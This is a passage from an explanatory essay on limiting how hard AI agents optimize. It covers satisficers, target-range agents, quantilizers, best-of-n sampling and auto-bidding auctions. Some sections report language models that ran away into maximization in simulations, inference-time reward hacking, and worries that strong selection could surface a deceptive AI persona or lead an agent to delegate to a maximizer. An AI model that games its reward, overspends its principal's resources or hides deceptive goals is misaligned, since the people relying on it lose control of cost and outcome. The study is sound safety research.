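Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that a superhuman AI would ever have enough resources. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI whose only goal is to paint one car red. It could still use extra energy to become more certain that the car was red, and to build defences so that nobody could ever repaint it. An AI with many goals would have a use for unlimited resources if there were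 even one goal that it could never fully satisfy, or never be certain it had achieved.

The red car is like the checking example with no cost per check. Once the agent counts that cost, it stops at a point that depends on how much success is worth and how quickly doubt falls. If each check halved the doubt and success were worth $1 billion instead of $100, the agent would stop after 29 checks. If doubt fell more slowly, to a half, a third and a quarter of its original level after one, two and three checks, and so on, the agent would make 8 checks for $100 and about 28,000 for $1 billion.

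Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that developers could train an AI to hold back reliably. In *It's Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, they argue that planning that just pushes towards a goal is simpler and more stable than planning that pushes a little and avoids building anything that would push harder. They present this as a recurring lesson of past research, which is weaker support than a direct test. In *Can we just make it lazy?*, they add that companies have little commercial reason to try, since customers don't want an AI that is lazy about their requests.

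### Ranking by effort and bounding the goal

Replying to Armstrong in the comments on *Defining a limited satisficer*, a reader called Vaniver suggested that a well-behaved satisficer should consider its options in order of effort and harmful side effects, starting with the lowest. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would consider adjusting the curtains very early and launching a satellite to block the sun much later, by which time it would already have found something adequate. If the order is exact, taking the first adequate option gives the same result as searching for the adequate option with the least effort and harmful side effects. Vaniver recommended only a rough order, because finding the exact minimum would take away the simplicity that makes satisficing useful.

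This reply works only if the agent ranks plans by the right criteria. Another commenter pointed out that a harmful plan may take little more effort than a harmless one. An agent that ranks plans by money alone could choose a $64 plan over a $65 one, even if only the cheaper plan leaves its colleagues with weeks of repairs.

Another solution is to bound the goal, so that exceeding the standard adds no value. This fixes a flaw in Armstrong's definition, which applies the standard to the expected result. A $64 gamble with a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $160,000 has an expected value of $160, so it meets the standard in the running example even though it will almost certainly pay nothing. If the agent counts no more than $160 of any result, the gamble's expected value is only 16 cents.

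A bound on value doesn't by itself stop the agent from spending. In the checking example, the value of the work is bounded at $100, but an agent that maximizes expected value without counting the cost still checks until it runs out of money. It stops if it also subtracts the cost. In the running example, an agent that subtracts its spending from a value bounded at $160 spends $64, because every dollar up to that point brings in at least $1.25 and further dollars bring in nothing.

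### Aiming for a target range

Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues in the SatisfIA research project propose agents that aim for a target instead of a minimum. In the simplest version, which SatisfIA describes in *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs*, the agent must make the expected total of some measure equal a chosen value. There are terrible ways to do this. An agent that had to restore the average temperature of pre-industrial times could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average came out right. The project's algorithm looks for more moderate actions:

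1. Before it starts, the agent calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach from each situation and after each possible action.
2. It gives each action its own target, as close to the current target as that action's range allows.
3. It picks one action whose target is at or below the current one and another whose target is at or above it. It then chooses between them at random, with probabilities that make the average equal the current target. If one action can match the target exactly, it can simply take that action.
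4. When it sees what happened, it moves its target to the same relative position in the new situation's range and repeats the process.

SatisfIA illustrates this with an agent that shops for apples. The agent can walk to the market or take public transport, which has a two-thirds chance of arriving in time. At the market it can buy one or two packs of three apples. Suppose its target is an expected three apples and it takes public transport. The expected total for that action can range from two to four apples, so the target is at the midpoint. If the agent reaches the market, the range becomes three to six and the target stays at the midpoint, which is now 4.5. It therefore buys one pack or two with equal probability. Over many trips it averages three apples, but on any one trip it is equally likely to bring home none, three or six. If it had walked, it would have bought one pack and always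 brought home three. The choice of actions still matters a great deal because the guarantee covers only the average.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the method to several measures at once, which can include cost, and to ranges instead of exact values. Its example is an instruction to buy ten pieces of fruit for at most one euro each. In the running example, a principal could ask for $150 to $170 of value and no more than $80 of spending. An efficient agent would then spend between $56 and $72. The spending limit is still necessary, because without it an agent could waste $800 and still produce a result within the value range.

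With several measures, comparing a lowest and a highest total isn't enough, so the algorithm finds a few reference plans whose expected results surround a point in the target set (three for two measures, four for three). At each step, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what each candidate action can achieve. The algorithm can choose one candidate freely, and mixes it with others that pull the average back towards the target. Dima and colleagues suggest using this freedom for safety, for example by favouring actions that resemble what people normally do. They advise against strictly minimizing any safety score used for this choice, since that would bring back the problems of optimization.

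They prove that the expected totals end up within the target set if the target is achievable, the agent knows the true probabilities and it can never return to an earlier situation. Agents that work on the open web don't meet the last two conditions. A range with an upper limit can also rule out worthwhile work. In the checking example, a target range of 95 to 98 percent allows four or five checks but not a sixth, although the sixth is worth more than it costs.

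### Whether language models hold a target

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025; revised February 2026) tested Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small language models now far behind the best, in a set of simple simulations. In one, the model had to keep an internal level, similar to hunger, close to a target. At each step it chose how much to eat, and random changes also moved the level. The model earned a point for each unit it ate. If the level was more than ten units from the target, the model lost ten points for every unit of the difference. Each model played ten runs of 100 steps and could see its whole history.

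Both models largely succeeded with one target, but with two independent targets, both sometimes drove one level far too high. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, but one ended 227 units too high. In another run, one level ended almost 11,000 units too high. On the second-to-last step of that run, the model earned 325 points for eating and lost more than 100,000 for missing the target.

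Another simulation had diminishing returns but no upper limit. At each step, the model split as many as ten units between two stockpiles, and it lost points if the stockpiles became unequal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into the first stockpile from step 11 and finished with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. An even split would have earned about a third more from harvesting, before counting the penalties. On the last step, the model gained about one point from its harvest and lost 460 for the imbalance. Performance improved when the instructions hinted that balance was beneficial, but in one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into one stockpile from step 6.

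Pihlakas and Kuriakose looked for failures by reading the logs, and they published examples instead of failure rates. Their results show that these failures happen, but not how common they are, and some runs had none. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta write in a separate summary, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that a model usually did not recover once it had begun to fail.

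The cause is uncertain. The points for eating may have encouraged the models to eat too much, but the models coped with the one-target version, which offered the same points. Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that models may fall back on maximizing a single goal, or may copy their own recent actions instead of following the instructions. The run that ended almost 11,000 units too high fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. In that run, GPT-4o mini mostly raised the amount it ate by five each time, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, as if continuing a number sequence. The models also didn't always take too much. When harvesting a crop that grew back, Claude 3.5 Haiku took more than was best, but GPT-4o mini took less.

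An agent that sets its own standard may be even less likely to stop. Pihlakas and colleagues cite *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), in which Lee, Shin and colleagues had language models play slot machines. The models went bankrupt substantially more often when they could choose their own target winnings and bet sizes.

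## Choosing at random from the better options

A satisficer may be free to choose any adequate plan, including a needlessly expensive one. A quantilizer has less freedom because it picks at random from the best plans in a base distribution of ordinary or trusted behaviour. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, proposed this kind of agent in *Quantilizers* (2016). According to MIRI's announcement of the work, *New paper*, the base distribution might weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The agent would then behave like a compromise between a person and a maximizer.

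The agent has one setting, q, which is a fraction between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. It takes the possible plans and the probability of each one under the base distribution, P.
2. It ranks the plans by how good it expects their results to be.
3. Starting with the best, it keeps plans until their combined base probability reaches q. If the last plan would take the total above q, it keeps only part of that plan's probability.
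4. It picks one of these plans at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

With q = 0.1, the agent picks from the top 10 percent of ordinary behaviour. With q = 1, it imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it picks the best plan in the base distribution.

### A ceiling on expected spending

The probabilities that the agent keeps add up to q, so it divides each of them by q to make the total 1. It never keeps more than P(a) for a plan a, so its probability of choosing that plan is

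Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q

No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. Now let c(a) be any cost of plan a that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all plans gives

Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ P(a)c(a)

The left side is the agent's expected cost, and the sum on the right is the average cost under the base distribution. If the cost is money, the agent's expected spending is at most 1/q times the base average. The same limit applies to tokens, tool calls or colleagues' time, even if the objective doesn't mention them. Among agents that stay within this limit for every possible cost, a quantilizer gets the best expected result, because it gives the best plans as much probability as the limit allows.

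Suppose the base distribution gives a 90 percent chance of a plan that spends $10 and a 10 percent chance of one that spends $100, for an average of $19, and the $100 plan has the better result. With q = 0.5, the agent chooses at random from the better half of the distribution, which contains all of the $100 plan's 10 percent and 40 percent from the $10 plan. Dividing the 10 percent by 0.5 gives a 20 percent chance of spending $100.

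| q | Chance of the $100 plan | Expected spending | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | $19 | $19 |
| 0.5 | 20% | $28 | $38 |
| 0.2 | 50% | $55 | $95 |
| 0.1 | 100% | $100 | $190 |

Spending stays below the ceiling because part of the base average comes from the $10 plan. If that plan were free, the base average would be $10, and an agent with q = 0.1 would spend $100, exactly ten times that average. A ceiling of $190 is no use to the principal when the most expensive plan costs $100. In this example, the ceiling is useful only if q is above 0.19.

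### Ranking by value or by surplus

The ceiling limits how far spending can rise, but it doesn't make the agent economical. Suppose that in the running example, where V(s) = 20√s, the base distribution is uniform over spending amounts from $0 to $400. The principal can tell the agent to rank these amounts by value or by net surplus.

| q | Spending, ranked by value | Average surplus | Spending, ranked by surplus | Average surplus |
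|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0 to $400 | $67 | $0 to $400 | $67 |
| 0.5 | $200 to $400 | $45 | $25 to $225 | $92 |
| 0.1 | $360 to $400 | $10 | $81 to $121 | almost $100 |

As q falls, the spending of an agent that ranks options by value moves towards the highest amount in the base distribution, so stronger selection leaves the principal worse off. If the agent ranks by surplus, its spending moves towards $100, the amount a surplus maximizer would spend. Like a surplus maximizer, this agent needs a money value for the result.

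### When a larger allowance changes spending

Raising the allowance to $900 changes nothing in either example, as long as the base distribution stays the same. A value maximizer would use the extra money, but a quantilizer can't choose a plan that has zero probability under the base distribution.

However, the base behaviour may change with the allowance. If the base distribution came from the records of federal agencies that spend whatever is left each September, a larger budget would lead to larger recorded purchases. Suppose a $900 allowance turns the $100 plan in the first example into a $900 plan. The base average rises from $19 to $99, and an agent with q = 0.5 spends $188 on average instead of $28. If every plan in the base distribution spends the full allowance, a quantilizer does too, whatever the value of q.

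### Averages and worst cases

The ceiling applies to average spending, so a single run can cost far more. Suppose a plan drawn from the base distribution costs $10 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and $10,000 in the other, for an average of just under $20. If the $10,000 plan has the best result, an agent with q = 0.1 chooses it once in every 100 runs. The agent's average spending is about $110, well below the ceiling of $200, but the principal sometimes has to pay $10,000. A budget cap would prevent this.

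The proof also requires a cost that can't be negative, so it covers money spent but not profit and loss. Suppose a trader's ordinary trades are equally likely to gain or lose $1,000, so the average loss is zero. An agent with q = 0.5 and a badly flawed way of ranking trades could choose a losing one every time, even though the bound, 1/q times the average loss, would still be zero. Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when an action's unmeasured effects can be good or bad without limit, only exact imitation of the base distribution has any guarantee.

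### Repeated choices

When an agent makes several choices, quantilizing each one separately can multiply the factor. In Taylor's example, the agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that amount. The base distribution picks both numbers uniformly at random. Suppose q is 1/8 and harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875, which happens in 1 of 64 cases under the base distribution.

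- **Each game separately:** the agent picks from the top eighth in both games, so both numbers are always above 0.875. Harm is 64 times as likely as under the base distribution.
- **Both games together:** the agent picks from the top eighth of all pairs, which are those that add up to at least 1.5. Harm occurs in one case out of eight, so it is only 8 times as likely.

Spending on unrelated tasks doesn't multiply like this. If the spending on each task is at most 1/q times its base average, the total is at most 1/q times the total base average. The problem returns when one choice determines whether there will be another, as when an agent decides after every step whether to continue.

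Suppose each step costs $10, longer runs have better results, and under the base distribution the agent has a 50% chance of continuing after each step, so an average run costs $20. An agent that quantilizes complete runs with q = 0.5 picks from those with at least two steps and spends $30 on average, below the ceiling of $40. If it quantilizes each decision instead, continuing is always in the better half, so it always continues and spends its whole allowance, whether that is $900 or $9,000, even though no single decision became more than twice as likely.

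Quantilizing complete runs avoids this, but the agent has to evaluate whole plans in advance, which is difficult when each step depends on the result of the previous one.

### Where the base distribution comes from

*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on open problems in the theory of agents, compares quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple. The pick is very likely safe, even though nobody has checked the individual apples. The essay also raises the questions of where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance while the risk grows, possibly until the agent suddenly fails.

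A language model trained on human writing is one possible source of options. In *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, Jermyn (2022) suggests asking a model to describe how a good person would accomplish the task, then sampling many answers. The model might occasionally write as someone who only believes they are good. Strong selection makes rare answers more common, including any in which the model plays a deceptive AI. Jermyn concludes that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its underlying model to the extent that it is more powerful. A reader replied that the better comparison is with a maximizer that has no trusted model behind it.

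Opinions also differ on whether a quantilizer would hand its task to a maximizer, as a satisficer might. MIRI's announcement argued that a quantilizer could avoid this if such delegation is bizarre under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its method when it builds other agents. Under the bound, if delegation to a maximizer has a probability of 1 in 1,000 under the base distribution, an agent with q = 0.01 could delegate as often as once in ten cases.

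### Is a quantilizer just a maximizer with fewer choices?

Some critics see a quantilizer as an ordinary maximizer that can send only a very short message. Suppose a maximizer has a fixed, numbered list of 4,096 random draws from the base distribution and can report only the number of its choice, which takes twelve bits. The list has a 98 percent chance of containing a plan from the top 1/1,024, so the maximizer can nearly always do at least as well as some plan that a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 might pick. In general, matching a quantilizer in this way takes about log₂(1/q) bits, plus a few extra.

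The argument also works in reverse if the base distribution favours plans with short descriptions. A plan that takes ten bits to describe then has a base probability of very roughly 1/1,024, so a quantilizer with a similar q should perform about as well. The critics conclude that if a limit on messages isn't enough to make a powerful AI safe, quantilizing isn't either.

This is a good argument about how well the two agents perform, but it doesn't show that they spend the same amount. "Spend the whole allowance" is a short message, so a maximizer with few bits might be able to send it. If the base distribution follows that plan once in a million cases, a quantilizer with q = 1/1,024 follows it at most about once in 1,000. The two agents carry similar risks only if the base distribution already makes harmful short instructions fairly likely, and nobody should trust such a distribution. The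 comparison is still useful for showing how much more an agent might spend to get better results, because each extra bit of choice halves q and doubles the ceiling on spending.

### Best-of-n sampling

Developers often generate n answers from a language model, score them and keep the best. This method, best-of-n sampling, is close to a quantilizer with q = 1/n. It can return plan a only if a appears among the n draws, which has probability at most n·P(a). The earlier proof then works with n in place of 1/q, so the expected cost of the chosen plan is at most n times the base average.

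The true increase can be much smaller. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability of each answer when no two have the same score. Best-of-n returns answer a with probability Fⁿ − (F⁻)ⁿ, where F is the chance that one draw scores no higher than a, and F⁻ is the chance that it scores lower. If a model has only two equally likely answers, the better one's probability rises from 1/2 to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so it never quite doubles, however large n is.

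In the example with the $10 and $100 plans, best-of-n picks the $100 plan whenever it appears among the draws.

| n | Chosen plan's cost, quantilizer with q = 1/n | Chosen plan's cost, best-of-n | n times the base average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $28 | $27 | $38 |
| 5 | $55 | $47 | $95 |
| 10 | $100 | $69 | $190 |

Best-of-10 costs less than the quantilizer because it has a 35 percent chance of never drawing the $100 plan. But these figures include only the cost of the chosen plan. If the developer has to carry out every attempt to find the best one, the expected cost is n times the base average, so the last column gives the expected cost as well as the ceiling.

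A quantilizer built by sampling has a similar expense, since it must draw 1/q plans on average to find one in the top fraction q. Drafting a plan may be much cheaper than carrying it out, but at $1 per draft and q = 0.001, choosing a plan that costs at most $100 would take about $1,000 of drafting. Jermyn doubts that the method is competitive because it uses a lot of computation to gain only a few bits of selection. The money may be better spent on training larger models for longer.

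### Experiments on limiting selection

Increasing n can also make the answers worse, which wastes the extra computing time. Developers usually score answers with a reward model, a program trained to predict which answers are good. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-n can return only answers the original model could produce, but that more samples expose rarer errors in the scoring.

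Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested this in *From Curiosity to Caution* with a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on two sets of mathematics problems and a set of varied reasoning tasks. They also trained a second program to recognise typical answers, using only questions from GSM8K, the easier mathematics set. The table compares choosing the answer with the highest reward score and choosing the most typical answer. The peak is the highest accuracy reached at any number of samples.

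| Test | Highest score: peak | Highest score: 512 samples | Most typical: peak | Most typical: 512 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.3% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 13.6% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

On GSM8K, combining the two measures did slightly better than using typicality alone, but it did worse on the other two sets. The results support the idea behind quantilizers that staying close to ordinary behaviour protects against errors in the score. The method isn't a quantilizer, though, because it picks the highest-ranked answer instead of choosing at random. It also still generates all 512 answers.

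Accuracy depends heavily on the quality of the reward model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, drew 8,192 answers per question from another small model, Phi-3-Mini. Compared with no selection, accuracy on GSM8K was 5.6 percent lower with the smallest of four reward models and 13.1 percent higher with the largest. Huang and colleagues also developed an algorithm that accepts each answer with a probability that rises with its score, and stops at the first one it accepts. A setting controls how closely the algorithm stays to the original model's behaviour, and the algorithm needed fewer answers when this setting was stricter.

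*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a softer version of best-of-n that chooses randomly among the n answers but favours those with higher scores. In one simulation, the reward model misjudged only the 5 percent of answers it rated highest. With about 50 or more samples, the softer method raised true quality by around 10 percent compared with always taking the top-scoring answer. It doesn't reduce the computing bill, because the model still generates all n answers. A smaller n does reduce the bill, and the paper also gives a way to find the n at which true quality peaks, given a sample of answers with known quality.

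*Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) addresses the same decline differently. Its method uses extra computing time to sample more accurately from a fixed target distribution, rather than to select ever more strongly for a high score.

These experiments mainly measured the quality of answers, so they don't test the 1/q ceiling on spending. Huang and colleagues also measured how many answers their algorithm needed, but not the resources used by the chosen answer itself. Sampling can also increase the use of tools. OpenAI's earlier *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, did better with best-of-64 than with reinforcement learning. OpenAI suggests that this may be partly because the best-of-64 version could visit many more websites.

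One of Carey's experiments with quantilizers came close to measuring resource use. In the game Mountain Car, a car has to get out of a valley, and the true score falls by one point for every time step it takes. Carey rewarded the agents for how far right the car was at each step. An agent trained to maximize this reward stayed on the right-hand hill without going to the finish line. Quantilizers, which learned from the games with the highest reward among 901 that a person had played, took fewer steps than the maximizer and so got better true scores. But they did somewhat worse than an agent that imitated all the games, perhaps because the games with the highest reward were not the quickest.

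## What happens when delegated agents compete

The value curves in the earlier sections were fixed, but in an auction, what a dollar buys depends on what other bidders spend. In an example from Feng and colleagues, two advertisers compete for one kind of ad space in a first-price auction. Each gives its bidding program a budget and no maximum bid. The programs spend their full budgets and divide the space in proportion to them. The table shows what happens to an advertiser with $1 as its rival's budget grows.

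| Rival's budget | Price of all the space | Share that $1 buys |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | $2 | 50% |
| $9 | $10 | 10% |
| $99 | $100 | 1% |

The rival also gets less for each extra dollar. Its first $9 buys 90 percent of the space, and another $90 buys only nine percentage points more. Prices respond this sharply to a bidder's spending only when that bidder already has nearly all the space, and a bidder with a small share hardly affects them.

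How far prices rise also depends on the bidders' objectives. Suppose two advertisers each have a budget of $80 and value all the space at $100. Value maximizers with no other limit spend $80 each. Surplus maximizers stop raising their bids when the price of all the space reaches $100, so they spend $50 each. Each advertiser gets half the space either way, so value maximizers each pay the platform $30 more for the same ads.

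### Liquid welfare and the price of anarchy

Economists usually judge an auction by adding up what each item is worth to the bidder who wins it. This works badly when bidders have budgets, because an advertiser may value an ad at $1,000 and have only $10 to spend. Researchers therefore use liquid welfare, which counts a result only up to the most that the bidder could pay for it. Aggarwal and colleagues define it as

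Σ min(Bᵢ, Vᵢ/τᵢ)

where Vᵢ is the value that bidder i receives, Bᵢ is its budget and τᵢ is its ratio floor. If an advertiser with a budget of $225 and a floor of 2 wins ads worth $300, it adds $150 to liquid welfare.

The price of anarchy measures how much liquid welfare an auction can lose in equilibrium, when no bidder can do better by changing only its own bids. It is the best possible liquid welfare divided by the liquid welfare in the worst equilibrium. A price of anarchy of 1 means every equilibrium achieves the best possible liquid welfare, and 2 means the worst equilibrium achieves half of it.

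### An equilibrium that loses almost half the value

Suppose two value maximizers, A and B, each have a ratio floor of 1 and no budget. They bid on two ads.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| First ad | $100 | $0 |
| Second ad | $1 | $98 |

The best outcome gives each bidder the ad it values more, for a liquid welfare of $198. But in a first-price auction, A can win the first ad for a cent, because B doesn't want it. If A also bids $99 for the second ad, it spends $99.01 in total on ads worth $101, so it still meets its floor. To win the second ad, B would have to pay more than $99 for something worth $98, which would put it below its floor. Neither bidder can do better, so this is an equilibrium, with a liquid welfare of only $101.

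The cause is the same cross-subsidy that led a bidding program to buy overpriced clicks, but here it also harms another bidder. A surplus maximizer would never pay $99 for an ad worth $1, so B would get the second ad.

The example follows a proof by Liaw, Mehta and Perlroth (2022) in *Efficiency of non-truthful auctions under auto-bidding*. They show that no auction without randomness can guarantee more than half of the best possible liquid welfare for such bidders if the highest bidder wins and prices rise without limit as bids rise. The first-price auction achieves this bound.

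Requiring each program to bid the same multiple of its value for every ad can prevent the loss in a first-price auction. To bid $99 for the second ad, A would also have to bid $9,900 for the first and pay that amount. The restriction doesn't help in a second-price auction, because A could bid $9,900 for the first ad and still pay nothing. Deng, Mao and colleagues conclude in *Autobidder's Dilemma* that more sophisticated bidding programs make first-price auctions less efficient.

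The table below gives the price of anarchy for bidders without budgets. All of these figures have been proven mathematically. The second-price result, which Aggarwal and colleagues report, assumes that bidders don't randomize.

| Bidders | Auction | Price of anarchy |
|---|---|---|
| Value maximizers, one multiplier each | Second-price | 2 |
| Value maximizers, one multiplier each | First-price | 1 |
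| Value maximizers, any bids | First-price | 2 |
| Surplus maximizers, any bids | First-price | 1.58 |
| Both kinds, any bids | First-price | 2.19 |

*Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (Deng, Mao and colleagues) proves the result for markets with both kinds of bidder. *Smoothness Meets Autobidding* (Colini-Baldeschi, Klumper and colleagues, 2025) extends the last three rows to the average results of programs that learn by minimizing regret. Such a program learns from experience until no single fixed choice would have done noticeably better on average. The paper also shows that when bidders count only part of their costs, the limit stays at 2 as long as no bidder counts more than 79 percent.

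Budgets can make the worst case much worse. Liaw, Mehta and Zhu (2023), in *Efficiency of Non-Truthful Auctions in Auto-bidding with Budget Constraints*, prove that with both budgets and ratio floors, the price of anarchy of a first-price auction for value maximizers equals the number of bidders. Suppose ten bidders have $10 each and all value a single ad at $100. A lottery would give each bidder a one-in-ten chance, worth $10, for a total liquid welfare of $100. The auction gives the ad to one bidder, for a liquid welfare of only $10, the winner's budget. If no ad is worth more than any bidder's budget, the price of anarchy falls back to 2. That case is closer to online advertising, where a campaign usually buys many cheap ads.

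Auctions among surplus maximizers also lose efficiency when the bidders have budgets. In *Tight Liquid Welfare Guarantees for Auctions with Budgets*, Kroll, Schäfer and Tsikiridis (2026) prove that the loss is at most a factor of 2.19 in first-price auctions, and 2 in second-price auctions if nobody bids above value. The first-price limit still holds when each bidder must use a single multiplier. That restriction makes first-price auctions fully efficient for value maximizers that have only ratio floors, but if they have budgets, it removes any limit on the loss. With one multiplier, a bidder that tries to win one more ad may win several and exceed its budget, so it may have to bid too low to win any.

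### What the seller earns

Bidders never pay more in total than their liquid welfare, and they pay exactly that much when every bidder reaches its budget or its ratio floor. Value maximizers usually spend until they reach one of these limits, so the platform tends to collect nearly everything they can pay.

In the example with two ads, surplus maximizers in a second-price auction would bid what each ad is worth to them. A would win the first ad for nothing and B would win the second for $1, so the platform would earn $1 from ads worth $198 to the winners. In the inefficient equilibrium with value maximizers, A wins both ads and pays B's bid of $98 for the second. The ads produce about half as much value, but the platform earns $98 instead of $1. Real auctions have more competition, so the difference should be smaller.

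Balseiro, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *The Landscape of Auto-Bidding Auctions*, compared how much a seller can earn with incomplete information about the bidders to first-best revenue, the most it could earn if it knew their values and ratio floors. With value maximizers, a well-designed auction can earn first-best revenue if the seller knows either the values or the floors, but not if it knows neither. With surplus maximizers, no auction can earn it when the seller knows only the values or only the floors.

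In the simplest case, a seller offers one item to one buyer at whatever value the buyer reports. A surplus maximizer who values the item at $100 can report $50 and keep the difference. A value maximizer with a floor of 1 gains nothing from the lower price, so it will report the full $100 if a lower report even slightly reduces its chance of getting the item. To get a surplus maximizer to report its true value, the seller has to leave it some of the surplus.

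Some methods of selling don't extract this money. *Revenue Guarantee of Anonymous Pricing for Mixed Bidders* (2026) recounts earlier theorems about a seller that posts one price for everyone. Under standard conditions, the seller is guaranteed about 37 percent of the best possible revenue when bidders maximize surplus and 32 percent when they maximize value. Each percentage is a share of a different maximum, so the two don't show which kind of bidder pays more.

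Reserve prices, the minimum prices a seller will accept, usually raise revenue from surplus maximizers without making the market more efficient. *Robust Auction Design in the Auto-bidding World* (Balseiro et al.) shows that they can increase both revenue and efficiency when bidders maximize value. Suppose the platform sets each bidder's reserve price at half of what the ad is worth to that bidder. A now has to pay $50 for the first ad, so it can no longer afford to outbid B for the second. Liquid welfare returns to $198. The platform needs a reasonable estimate of each bidder's values, and a reserve price above an ad's true value could prevent a good sale.

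### Why an owner may reward sales

A principal may choose an objective that leads its agent to overspend, because this can make a rival hold back. John Vickers described this in *Delegation and the Theory of the Firm* (1985). Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), and Steven Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), developed similar models. In these models, the owners of competing firms first choose how to reward their managers. The managers then see each other's contracts and decide how much to produce.

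Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 per unit, and the market price is $40 minus their total output. The first unit could therefore sell for about $30 more than it costs. If a firm makes q units and its rival makes r, its profit is

q(30 − q − r)

A manager who maximizes profit produces (30 − r)/2 units when the rival produces r. When both managers do this, each produces 10 units, the price is $20 and each firm earns $100.

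An owner can instead reward the manager for sales revenue minus λ times costs, a hybrid objective that auction researchers also use. With λ = 0.4, the manager acts as if each unit cost $4 and produces (36 − r)/2. The table shows one firm's output and its profit after full costs.

| Own manager | Rival maximizes profit | Rival counts 40% of costs |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizes profit | 10 units, $100 | 8 units, $64 |
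| Counts 40% of costs | 14 units, $112 | 12 units, $72 |

Each owner earns more by rewarding sales, whatever the rival does. But when both owners do it, each firm produces 12 units and its profit falls from $100 to $72. Customers benefit, because the price falls from $20 to $16.

Neither owner gains by going back to rewarding pure profit unless the other does too. If only one does, its manager cuts output from 12 units to 8, and the rival's manager responds by raising output from 12 to 14. The price rises only to $18, so the firm earns $8 on each of 8 units, or $64. If the rival had stayed at 12 units, the firm could have cut its output to 9 and earned $81.

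No other value of λ would raise the first firm's profit either. If the rival's manager counts 40 percent of costs, the rival produces 18 − q/2 units when the first firm produces q. The first firm's profit is then q(12 − q/2), which is highest at 12 units, the amount its manager already produces.

The argument depends on the rival seeing the contract and believing it won't change. An owner who could secretly switch back to pure profit would earn the $81, so a private promise to reward sales has no strategic value. The argument also depends on how firms compete. Fershtman and Judd, and Sklivas, found that owners want less aggressive managers when firms set prices for similar but not identical products. They choose a λ above 1, which makes the manager charge more and sell less, and the rival responds by raising its prices too.

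The conflicting studies of executive pay don't settle whether owners use pay to influence rivals. Even a clear link between pay and sales wouldn't show that this was their aim.

### Misreporting costs to one's own agent

Software can create the same incentive without any contract. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies people who give private information to learning programs that repeatedly play a game for them. In one example, a two-firm quantity game like the one above, each user tells its program what a unit costs to make, and the programs learn how much to produce by minimizing regret.

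Kolumbus and Nisan prove that users usually have a reason to mislead their own programs. With the numbers from the example above, a user who reports the most profitable false cost while its rival is honest earns $112.50 instead of $100. When both users misreport, each claims a cost of $4 instead of $10. Each user's output rises from 10 to 12 units and its profit falls from $100 to $72, exactly as in the contract model.

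The rival's program only has to observe the higher output and learn to produce less, and it needs no information about the false report. This makes the strategy easier to use than a managerial contract. However, the theorems concern long-run averages, and the user must keep the false report in place long enough for the rival's program to adapt.

Kolumbus and Nisan prove that misreporting never lowers total output in any two-firm game of this type. If both firms stay in the market, neither earns more than it would if both were honest. But a firm with much lower costs can sometimes drive the other out and earn more.

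Misreporting to one's own agent does not always leave users worse off. In games like matching pennies, where one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to avoid a match, users have reasons to misreport but end up with the same payoffs as if both had been honest. In another example, both users gain from misreporting.

In a companion paper on auctions with two learning programs, Kolumbus and Nisan found that users can gain by misreporting their values in a second-price auction, a format that normally rewards honesty. In a first-price auction, they found that honest reporting is an equilibrium.

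### Choosing budgets and targets strategically

Advertisers can also influence each other through the budgets they choose. Suppose the two advertisers from the earlier case, who each value all the ad space at $100, pick their budgets knowing that their spending will move the price. In the model of Feng and colleagues, a budget of $25 each is an equilibrium. Each then gets half the space, worth $50, and keeps a surplus of $25. If one raised its budget to $30, its share would rise to about 54.5 percent, and it would gain about $4.55 of value for an extra $5.

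The same market has another equilibrium that is much worse for the advertisers. If each sets a budget of $100 and a maximum price of $100 for all the space, the price is $100 and neither has any surplus. If one advertiser lowers its budget, the price stays at $100 because the other buys the space it gives up.

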